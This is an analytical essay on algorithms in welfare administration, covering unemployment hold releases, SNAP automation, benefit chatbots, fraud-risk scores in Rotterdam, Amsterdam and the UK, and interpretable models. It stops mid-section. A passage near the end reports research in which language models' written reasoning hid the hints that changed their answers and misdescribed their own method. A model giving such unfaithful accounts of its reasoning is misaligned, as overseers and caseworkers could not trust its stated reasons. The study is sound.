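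The model accounted for a modest share of the holds released. The department used it to release 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021, and removed 3.0 million by all methods in the fiscal year. Ho and colleagues estimate the model's share while it was in use at 22.5%, but they spread the 3.0 million over two years. The auditors' total covers only the twelve months to June 2021, so the share was probably closer to a tenth. The model mattered most at the beginning. In about a week in mid-December, the department released 45,913 holds, equal to nearly half the backlog two weeks earlier. Many of those claimants very likely got their money sooner as a result.

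The department expected many of these releases to be wrong. Each week its staff projected an error rate for the proposed batch and asked managers to approve it, with no upper limit on the rate they could accept. Between December and June, the projections ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. The projected rate for the 45,913 holds in mid-December was about 23%, which implies that roughly 10,500 should have stayed in place. The department accepted lower rates once the backlog had shrunk, and from mid-September 2021 they were between 2.2% and 4.1%. Not every wrong release led to a wrong payment, but when one did, the claimant could keep the money because state law does not let the department collect overpayments caused by its own mistakes.

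All these rates are projections from tests that the department ran before it started using the model. One test compared the model's predictions with staff decisions on 27,600 holds in November 2020. Once the model was in use, the department did not check a sample of the holds it released, and the auditors concluded that it had not properly monitored the model's accuracy. The department replied that nothing relevant had changed since the tests, that a small new sample would be less informative than the large original one, and that holding claims back for manual review would delay people. But staff could have avoided any delay by reviewing a sample after releasing the holds. Although federal quality reviews found more department errors after the model was introduced, this is weak evidence against it because the department was also dealing with new staff, new programmes and a surge in complicated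 claims.

The model's 23% error rate cannot be compared directly with caseworkers' because the department had no error rate for their handling of holds. It pointed instead to appeals in 2019, when judges reversed its decision in 35% of those filed by claimants and 26% of those filed by employers. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to decisions that were not appealed. Ho and colleagues mention a federal quality measure with a corresponding figure of 29% to 33%, but it covers whole decisions and marks staff down for inadequate explanations as well as wrong results. The model's rate covers single holds. It also treats the caseworker's answer as correct, so a model would score well even if it copied mistakes that staff had made for years.

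Other parts of the system stayed slow. WisBusiness' *DWD officials working to modernize systems following latest LAB report* (2021) reports that the department resolved only 17.5% of appeals within 45 days in May 2021, when the standard was 80%. About 14,500 appeals were waiting that spring. According to TMJ4's *Audit*, a local television report on an earlier review, the department sent 514,026 of 662,731 applicants for adjudication between March and October 2020 although it already had the information to process their claims. If that is right, the department could have shortened the original queue without a model by processing many of those claims directly.

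### Two robots for food assistance renewals

Connecticut and Georgia used software for a more routine job, helping to process the periodic renewals that SNAP households must complete. The software copies answers from the online renewal form into the eligibility system, compares them with other records and leaves notes for a caseworker, who must make the final decision under federal rules. *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wroblewska, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) examined the results for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA).

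In Connecticut, renewals that the robot processed in full took an average of 10.5 days to reach a decision, compared with 3.8 days for renewals that staff handled alone. The robot usually finished its part about two and a half days after the form arrived, and the file then waited another eight days for a caseworker. The gap was still about six days after the researchers allowed for differences in households' types of income. They could not tell whether the robot's cases were harder in other ways or whether staff gave its tasks a lower priority.

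Mistrust probably contributed. The state offered little training when it launched the robot, and some caseworkers thought its unfinished cases came from a colleague who was shirking. Several redid the robot's checks before continuing. They had reason to be careful, because the agency normally sends a correction to whoever last authorised a case, and nobody had made clear what would happen if the robot had caused the error.

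The estimated financial return was also poor. Connecticut's robot cost about $1.1 million, including a year of running costs. Staff who tested it thought it saved them nine minutes per case. On that assumption, the benefits would cover 10% of the costs after one year and 53% after ten. To break even in the first year, the state would have had to put ten times as many cases through the robot, or save 1.6 hours on each, which is longer than a caseworker normally spends on a case. Wroblewska and colleagues probably underestimate the benefits, because they could put a value only on staff time. Staff said that the notes were clear and that the robot made few mistakes, but the state had no data for estimating what these benefits were worth.

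Georgia's robot also cost about $1.1 million, and its benefits exceeded its costs within a year. Most of the estimated benefit came from accuracy. The payment error rate was 4.5% in cases that the robot had worked on and 18.4% in the state's general quality sample. The benefit did not come from faster decisions, since the number of days to a decision rose by about three when the robot arrived, a change that was not statistically significant.

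That comparison overstates the robot's advantage because the robot worked mainly on renewals that needed no interview, while the general sample included new applications and reports of changed circumstances, which give staff more chances to make a mistake. Some of the difference may be real, since a robot does not mistype an address and its warnings direct staff to inconsistent figures. But if the accuracy gain is left out, the project fell slightly short of covering its first-year costs, even assuming it saved staff ten minutes on every case. Two of the three frontline workers interviewed also said that about one case in ten did not return to a caseworker's queue after the robot finished with it. Those households could lose benefits without anyone having decided to stop them.

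The clearest gain for claimants came from a smaller project in New Mexico. Clients there could once wait more than two hours to speak to a caseworker about a change of address. They now spend an average of ten minutes in a live chat, then a robot enters the new address in about four minutes and a caseworker later confirms it. Researchers in a child protection field experiment assigned cases to a risk score at random. None of the three states did this with its robot, so it is hard to separate the robots' effects from those of the pandemic and changing workloads.

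### Chatbots and document tools

Chatbots are meant to provide a different benefit, which is answers when the phone lines are closed. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on the websites of 26 states and asked each one three questions about unemployment insurance. Fourteen gave a helpful answer to the simplest question, how to file a claim. Eight gave useful guidance on which documents to have ready, and six gave a relevant answer about eligibility after leaving a job for health reasons. New Jersey's chatbot responded to the question about documents with a notice that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which could easily lead someone to think that no benefits were available. Georgia's chatbot could not answer the question about documents either, although the state had advertised that it identified requests accurately 99% of the time.

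Five of the chatbots appeared to use language models, and these did considerably better. Ho and colleagues gave them eleven harder questions. Indiana's answered ten correctly, Florida's nine, Michigan's six and South Dakota's three. They were not misled by the false premise of a trick question about quitting an unpleasant job, but they were weaker on dates and sums. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant must have earned one and a half times the wages of the best quarter. It then said that $7,000 was not enough when that quarter's wages were $3,000, although the requirement was $4,500. Mississippi's gave the maximum weekly benefit as $275 instead of $235.

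Eleven questions are too few to rank the states reliably, but the answers reveal a new kind of risk. When an older chatbot fails to understand a question, the failure is usually obvious. The Florida answer looks like a proper calculation, and a claimant who believed it might never apply, losing the benefit while the agency saved a phone call. She would also have little hope of a remedy, because US courts almost never hold the government to its staff's mistaken advice, and Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbots the same way.

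Claimants who phone an agency often cannot reach a person. In 2021, researchers phoned government offices 2,000 times and reached a person on fewer than 40% of their calls to unemployment agencies. A chatbot that is usually right could therefore be an improvement for claimants, but a fall in the number of calls would not prove it. North Carolina's agents received fewer calls after the state introduced a tool that lets people check the status of a claim, but the state had also installed an automated phone menu, and Ho and colleagues note that some callers may have given up. Satisfaction can also be misleading. In an experiment by the UK's Behavioural Insights Team, people with a chatbot took slightly longer to find information but felt that the task was easier.

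Published figures on back-office work mostly measure volume. Kela's platform processed 16 million attachments in Finland in 2024. This could plausibly save a lot of clerical time, but how much depends on the platform's mistakes. Suppose that sorting an attachment by hand takes 20 seconds. The platform would then save about 89,000 hours a year. But if it misfiled 2% of the attachments and each took ten minutes to find and correct, staff would spend about 53,000 of those hours correcting errors. (The times and the error rate are invented.) Even if the net saving is large, whether Finnish claimants get their decisions sooner depends on whether document sorting was delaying them and on what Kela does with the hours saved.

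The German tool for job adverts is easier for staff to check case by case, but its performance figures are on the Federal Employment Agency's intranet, so outsiders cannot compare them with the work of unaided staff. Nevada has been developing a tool with Google that reads the transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommends a decision, reportedly cutting several hours of work to five minutes. Officials say that a person reviews every decision, but a referee who reads the transcript to check the recommendation loses much of the time saved. Either decisions take longer than five minutes once review is included, or the review is less thorough than that.

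*Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen*, a 2026 report by Sweden's social insurance inspectorate, examines how much further the agencies that run social insurance and pensions could automate their work. According to the summary in *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026), the response from the social insurance agency Försäkringskassan, the agencies could automate more steps, but more extensive automation is limited by the way the benefit rules are written, a shortage of reliable digital information, and old IT systems that need maintenance and replacement. The inspectorate warned that politicians may expect more than the agencies can deliver. Försäkringskassan had no objections to the report, even though it would gain much from promising quick savings.

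A better model does not remove these limits. Someone still has to ask the claimant when a benefit depends on whether she "reasonably" needs help, or when no register records her rent. Sweden's pensions agency, Pensionsmyndigheten, has made several changes to automate more of its housing supplement, but it still does not handle pensioners' reports of changed circumstances in time. There are more reports than before, and many arrive at the start of the year, when the agency does not have enough staff to handle them.

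### Checking food assistance before payment

In the United States, states now have a financial reason to use AI differently, to find mistakes in food assistance before payments go out. The federal government has until now covered the full cost of SNAP benefits themselves. From October 2027, states will have to pay 5% of that cost if their payment error rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% in most cases above that. Florida's official rate for 2025 was 12.97%, which could cost the state up to $1 billion a year, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise*. A $4 million contract for an AI system is small by comparison. Marketplace reports that states are spending millions of dollars on such systems without having tested them.

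Michigan has published more figures than most states. Its health department uses a system built on Google's Vertex AI to read SNAP cases line by line before payment. The state's payment error rate was nearly 10% in the year before it reported on the tool. In March 2026 the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that the system had completed 17,500 reads in three months, far more than staff could manage by hand. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that in about 1,500 reads the tool had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors.

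That works out at around $100 for each of the 1,500 reads, or less than $9 for each of the 17,500 if the other reads found nothing. The important word is "potential". Knezek did not give the number of flags that caseworkers confirmed, so there is no rate of false alarms. Nor did he separate overpayments from underpayments, although a tool that finds money owed to families is quite different from one that only finds money to withhold. A proper estimate of the gain would also need:

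- the cost of the software and of the staff time spent on its flags;
- the number of errors that ordinary checks would have caught anyway;
- the number of correct payments that arrived late because of a flag;
- the number of errors that the tool missed.

Some of the same questions apply to the savings that the UK government attributes to its model for benefit advances. The missing figures matter more in Michigan because the state has falsely accused unemployment claimants of fraud. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, has asked for records that would show how well the new tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

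The payment error rate, which states are trying to lower, does not count wrongful rejections, as Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* points out, citing the Brookings Institution. If Michigan's software flags Ruth's uneven wages and a caseworker approves her for too much, the overpayment counts towards the rate, but wrongly refusing her out of caution does not. A state could therefore lower its rate while making more wrong decisions. Knezek described the tool as targeting cases "most likely for fraud", but the rate does not measure fraud.

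Florida's preliminary error rates cannot be used to judge whether its AI tool works, because the state signed the contract on 11 September, after the period they cover. The rate rose from 14.49% through March 2026 to 14.61% through May. WLRN reports that the legislature's effort to reduce errors, which included the AI contract, appears to have had the opposite effect, but the tool cannot have caused this increase.

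Later figures will also be hard to interpret. In September a federal court ruled that the USDA had given states too little time to apply new SNAP rules before counting their mistakes, and in November the department let states recalculate their rates. That alone could lower Florida's rate. The number of people receiving SNAP in the state also fell by 22% in the year to July 2026, which may have changed the mix of cases. Florida also has a perverse incentive, because it will not have to contribute until the 2030 fiscal year if its final rate for 2026 is above 13.3%, so a modest improvement could cost the state more, and sooner, than no improvement.

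### How many flagged claims are correct

Even without Michigan's false alarm rate, we can work out what a reasonably good model would produce. Suppose 2% of an agency's 100,000 claims are wrong, which makes 2,000 wrong claims and 98,000 correct ones. The agency has enough staff to review 10,000 claims. If it picked them at random, it would expect to find 200 wrong ones.

Now suppose it has a model that is three times better than random selection. The share of flagged claims that are wrong is then:

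3 × 2% = 6%

Of the 10,000 flagged claims, 600 are wrong and 9,400 are correct, so 94% of the people the model flagged have done nothing wrong. The model has tripled the number of errors that staff find, but it has missed 1,400 of the 2,000 wrong claims.

This happens because correct claims vastly outnumber wrong ones, so even a small fraction of them makes a large crowd. A perfect model would not solve the problem if the agency insisted on filling all 10,000 places, since there are only 2,000 wrong claims to find and the other 8,000 would have to be correct. The result changes a good deal when errors are more common:

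| Share of all claims that are wrong | Wrong claims among 10,000 flagged | Correct claims among 10,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 9,400 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 4,000 |

A state's payment error rate is a share of dollars, so the state cannot look it up directly in the first column. A 10% rate could come from many small mistakes or a few large ones. The first column should also count only the kind of problem the tool is looking for. Fraud is much rarer than error, so a tool that finds mistakes reasonably well may be very poor at finding fraud. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that low rates of fraud also leave developers with little data to train on, which makes both kinds of error more likely.

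The agency in the example does save time. If each review takes half an hour, 10,000 reviews take 5,000 hours. Staff spend a little over eight hours for each wrong claim they find with the model, compared with 25 hours if they choose claims at random. But if every flagged household has to spend two hours finding and sending in payslips, those with correct claims spend a total of 18,800 hours proving that they were right. That is nearly four times as long as the staff spend, and it would not appear in a cost-benefit study like Connecticut's, which counted only employees' time.

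How much a false positive harms someone like Ruth also depends on whether her payments continue during the review. Wisconsin's department used its model only to release payments, so public funds bore most of the cost of its mistakes. A check before payment puts more of the risk on the household. Texas goes further with one narrow group. Guidance from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2025) describes a robot that compares the state's SNAP records with death records and, when it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, updates the case to send a notice that benefits will stop. Nearly all those notices presumably concern people who have died, but if a death record is wrong, the recipient has to prove to the agency that she is alive.

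## Does accuracy require a model people cannot follow?

Even a model that triples the number of errors staff find will mostly flag correct claims, so agencies have good reason to want a more accurate one. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a more accurate model does not necessarily have to be more complicated, so claimants and caseworkers may not have to give up explanations to get accuracy. Rudin calls the common belief in this trade-off a myth, mainly for structured data such as income or number of children. In Rudin's work on New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

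### A score that Ruth could check

Imagine that an agency uses four inputs to choose claims for review. The weights here are invented.

| Input | Weight | Ruth's file | Adds to her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −3.0 |
| Income changes in the past six months | +0.3 each | 4 | +1.2 |
| Missing documents | +0.8 each | 1 | +0.8 |
| Earlier overpayment | +1.0 if yes | no | 0 |
| Full years on the benefit | −0.2 each | 2 | −0.4 |
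| Total | | | −1.4 |

The logistic formula turns this total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.4) ≈ 0.20

If the agency reviews every claim above 15%, it will review Ruth's. But perhaps she did send the missing payslip and the agency misfiled it. Without the 0.8 added for the missing payslip, her total is −2.2 and her probability is about 10%, so her claim would not be reviewed. Anyone with a calculator can show that the misfiling led to the review. A welfare lawyer could also object to the weight on income changes, because it counts against everyone with irregular hours.

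People can follow a simple model only if the agency publishes the weights. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored claimants with a simple spreadsheet for two decades, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* had to reconstruct the calculation.

An "explainable boosting machine" is a more flexible version of the same idea. It replaces each fixed weight with a curve, and some of its terms can combine two inputs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form:

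f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

The first two income changes might now add almost nothing and the third a great deal. Staff can print the curves, read off what each fact contributes and add up the results.

A gradient boosting machine is much harder to follow. It consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors left by the trees before it. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a number, and the model adds these numbers together. A patient person could trace Ruth's case through every tree and reach the right total, but would still not know how much the missing payslip mattered. The payslip might come up in 80 trees, and its effect in each could depend on whether she has children or has moved recently, so there is no single weight to subtract. A language model is harder still, because it has billions of weights and none of them stands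 for payslips or wages.

### What complexity adds when predicting people's lives

The best-known test of prediction on social data is the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, mostly from interviews and home visits between a child's birth and age nine. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports how well 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

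The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many other entries. It used four inputs chosen by an expert: the mother's race, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests the data did not contain much of what mattered.

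Those six outcomes do not appear to be unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each, and found most of them hard to predict. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the best models typically did little better than an extremely simple benchmark. However, the researchers used only half the sample, 2,121 families, and standard methods that picked at most 50 inputs, so they could have missed gains that need more data or newer techniques.

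Complex models with more data can clearly beat a crude formula. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers covering about six million people. The competition scored models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the actual births and predicts few that never happen. On the registers, a set of decision trees scored 0.59 and a language model trained on written-out life histories scored 0.57. A logistic regression with a few demographic facts scored only 0.19.

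The survey results suggest that much of this gap came from the information the models used. In the survey, the demographic regression scored 0.25 and the best model 0.76, but a regression that used only people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64, so asking one question achieved most of the improvement. A benefits agency may likewise learn more by asking Ruth why her income changed than by adding another hundred trees to its model.

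Unemployment offices are a closer comparison because many try to predict which jobseekers will be out of work for a long time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) tested four methods on German records of 89,710 unemployment spells that began in 2016. Each method flagged the 10% of spells it rated most likely to last over a year. The ranking score below is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen long spell above a randomly chosen short one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

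| Method | Ranking score | Flagged spells that were long | Long spells found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.700 | 32.8% | 25.6% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.760 | 35.1% | 27.4% |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 36.5% | 28.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.770 | 37.4% | 29.2% |

The penalised regression is still additive, but it shrinks the weights on inputs that help little. This improved the ranking score six times as much as the later switch to gradient boosting. But boosting found about 200 more of the 11,508 long spells than the penalised regression did. An office would have to decide whether that justifies a model its advisers cannot read. The additive model is not easy to read either, as it had 157 inputs available.

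*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares a boosted model with a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper and requires each jobseeker to answer at most four questions. The tree found 1–8% fewer of the people at highest risk than the boosted model, depending on how many people the office could screen. The office could make up the difference by screening more people. Even the boosted model had an R² of only 0.15.

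Rudin's claim holds up well in these studies, but not in every case. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven standard datasets, also using a form of F1. On one, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best opaque model 0.716, while on another the scores were 0.358 and 0.974. A decision tree reached 0.932 on the second, so the poor result came partly from choosing the wrong simple model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. Good simple models can also take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

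Finding a mistake in a claim already on file also differs from predicting a child's grades six years ahead. The mistake exists now and may show up in payroll records, so complex models could have more to find. Salganik and colleagues sensibly recommend that policymakers compare complex models with simple ones and with experts in the setting where they will be used.

### Reading is a different task

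Complex models have a clear advantage with images, speech and free text. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared methods of reading handwritten digits. A linear model that gave each pixel a weight misread 12% of them, and a neural network misread less than 1%. If errors are independent, the linear model would get about 40% of four-digit wages wrong and the network less than 4%. The state chatbots that used language models also answered questions far better than the scripted ones.

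Ruth would be worse off if the agency gave up a more accurate document-reading model to gain an explanation. The weight on a pixel would mean nothing to her, and she or her caseworker could check the figure anyway with a side-by-side display like the one in the German job-advert tool. An agency can therefore let a neural network read the document and use a published formula to decide what happens next. This separation no longer works when a language model both reads the file and recommends the decision, because the page may not contain a correct answer to compare with its advice.

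### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021 it ranked them with a model, first built by the consultancy Accenture, that was meant to predict who was breaking the rules. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes a gradient boosting machine with 500 trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated roughly 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

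The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks had found some kind of violation in about 21% of cases, so about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken a rule. Nobody seems to have published a test of a simple model on the same data, but a simple model would not have had to be very good to match that result.

Many of the model's problems came from its training data. It learned from 12,707 past investigations, about half of which had found a violation. Only 52 of the people investigated were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880, yet being young raised the score more than any other factor. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the records did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. The software also converted one comment field into a 1 if the caseworker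 had written anything and a 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

So many inputs also create more chances for error. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 facts about each person. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a file with 15 inputs has a 14% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a file with 315 inputs has a 96% chance.

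Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of some charts. The journalists made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. When the journalists changed the language inputs together, it was 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. They did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

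They also turned a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815th from the bottom, into an invented single mother called Sara. Changing his sex to female moved him 4,542 places closer to an investigation, two children added 2,134, a recent break-up 3,267 and trouble paying bills 1,959. That put Sara in the top tenth. These effects vary from person to person. The trees use different criteria for men and women, so being male can raise one person's score and lower another's.

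van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified such biases before using the model by examining its input categories. That is at least partly right, since anyone who saw language on the list could have guessed the effect on migrants. The list would not have revealed how large the effect was, or how being a mother and having little money combine. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its next model would be easy to explain.

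### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. Caseworkers there pick out suspicious welfare applications for investigation, and more than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use Smart Check to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

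The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. The Municipality of Amsterdam promised in a public register that the tool would show which data had led to a flag. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. The council's objections persuaded the city to remove some inputs, including age, but the council wanted the experiment stopped. It argued that scoring every application was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

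The city tested for bias by measuring the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* puts this share at 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants for the original model. Among the people it flagged, however, the model was wrong about a larger share of the Dutch (40%) than of the non-Dutch (33%). Both results can be true because the model flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the first measure on the grounds that a needless investigation harms the person investigated.

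Data scientists then changed the weight of past cases in the model's training data. When investigators had found a problem, the team gave the case less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. The team did the opposite when investigators had found nothing. This almost closed the gap in wrongful flags by nationality, but it widened a gap between parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

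These results did not hold in the 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check sent more people for investigation than the old process, and investigations were about as likely to find a problem as before. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced them. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

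The pilot did not test a more complex model, so its failure does not show that Amsterdam needed one. Amsterdam's training data had a problem that Rotterdam's shared. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess of flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Although staff could read every curve in the model, they could not foresee whom it would wrongly flag the following summer.

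People involved drew different lessons. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the whole idea was wrong because it judged people by data on others' past behaviour. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with claimants.

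Smart Check led the city to investigate more people without finding problems more often, which was a good reason to end the pilot however the old process performed. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. That would be a fair criticism if bias had been the only reason to stop.

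### Explanations produced afterwards

LIME is one of the most common ways to explain a model's score after the fact. It makes many slightly altered copies of Ruth's file, has the model score each copy and fits a small additive formula to the scores. The formula describes roughly how the model scores people very similar to her. SHAP instead divides her score among the facts in her file. In principle, it adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the score.

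SHAP's averages can mislead people about how much correcting an error would change their score. Suppose a model gives most people a score of 10, and neither irregular hours nor a new address alone changes that, but people with both get 50. If the hours are counted first, they add nothing and the address adds 40. If the address is counted first, the hours add the 40. SHAP averages the two orders and credits each factor with 20. If Ruth's record shows both, a letter telling her that her irregular hours added 20 points would be correct by that definition, but if the agency had recorded her hours wrongly, correcting them would lower her score by 40.

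According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), explanations from both methods may not match the model. Rudin makes the stronger claim that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a claimant cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%. An explanation may also match the model's results by using different facts. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race, a second model could reproduce those predictions from race and falsely give race as the reason for them.

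Rudin's argument does not apply to every kind of explanation. The journalists in Rotterdam reran the real model with one fact changed, which gives an exact answer about that model. "With the payslip on file, we would not have selected you" is true if the rerun confirms it, and Ruth can learn from it what to correct. The rerun does not show that payslips should affect who is selected. The altered file may also describe an unlikely person, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler, and the training data may have included few such people.

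Language models add another difficulty, because they can write a fluent reason for almost anything. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models by adding hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning disclosed its use 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

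Researchers at Anthropic also looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Companies have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more accurately, but an agency would have to test that on its own cases.

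Suppose a language model reads Ruth's file and recommends a review, citing her irregular wages, when an anonymous complaint from a neighbour actually changed its answer. Her caseworker would check the wages and probably never think about the complaint. Running the model again without the complaint would reveal its effect, but somebody would have to suspect it first.

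## How much opaqueness comes from secrecy?

A caseworker may never find out what changed a language model's answer. With a risk score, though, the agency knows what the score is for, which facts go into it and, if it has run tests, how often the score is wrong. Many agencies withhold much of this information, nearly always on the grounds that fraudsters would use it to avoid detection. That reason is convincing for some of what they withhold and very weak for the rest.

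### The UK's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit (UC) is the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for a repayable advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to see applicants in person before paying an advance. After it moved applications online, fraudsters made a suspected 100,000 false claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) traces the department's 2021 anti-fraud model to an audit report on those losses.

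DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official public record of the model, describes how the model works. It was trained on past requests whose outcome the department knew. When someone asks for an advance, the model uses details from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. It refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance.

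DWP does not tell the employee that the model chose the case, or what score it gave. It also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low risk, so staff cannot assume that everything in the queue is suspicious. This is a sensible guard against automation bias, but it also means that the person handling the case could not tell a claimant like Ruth why her advance was late if she rang to ask.

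DWP says the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. A fairness assessment with the same title, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the exact figure as 2.9 and explains the calculation. Staff review random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests, and DWP combines the two samples "in equal proportions". It then compares the share of frauds among the high-risk requests with the share in the combined sample.

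Taken literally, that method could not produce 2.9. Suppose staff found fraud in 20% of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones. If each group made up half the sample, the sample's rate would be 10% and the model would be exactly twice as good. Any fraud in the low-risk half would lower the ratio. DWP must therefore weight the results or mean something else by equal proportions, perhaps that it samples the same fraction of each group. The figure may well be right, but nobody outside the department can reproduce it.

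A ratio also doesn't show what share of the people flagged are innocent, which is the figure that matters most to claimants. As the earlier calculation showed, most of them can be innocent even when a model is three times better than chance. DWP has not published the number of referrals or the share that staff go on to reject. It has come closest in a letter to MPs, quoted by Trendall, in which Peter Schofield, then the department's top official, wrote that the model had "directly saved less than £5m over the last three years", from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The published figures, which work out at roughly 2,300 rejections a year, are consistent with a fairly good detector that refers 10,000 requests a year, of which staff reject 23%, or a poor one that refers 100,000, of which they reject 2.3%.

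The savings are small, at less than £1.7 million a year. When Trendall's sister publication asked whether they exceed the cost of the model, DWP did not say. In the public record, the department says the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud, but in his letter Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud than the model did directly. The model may also deter some fraudsters, and a count of rejected requests would not include them.

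### Whom the model refers

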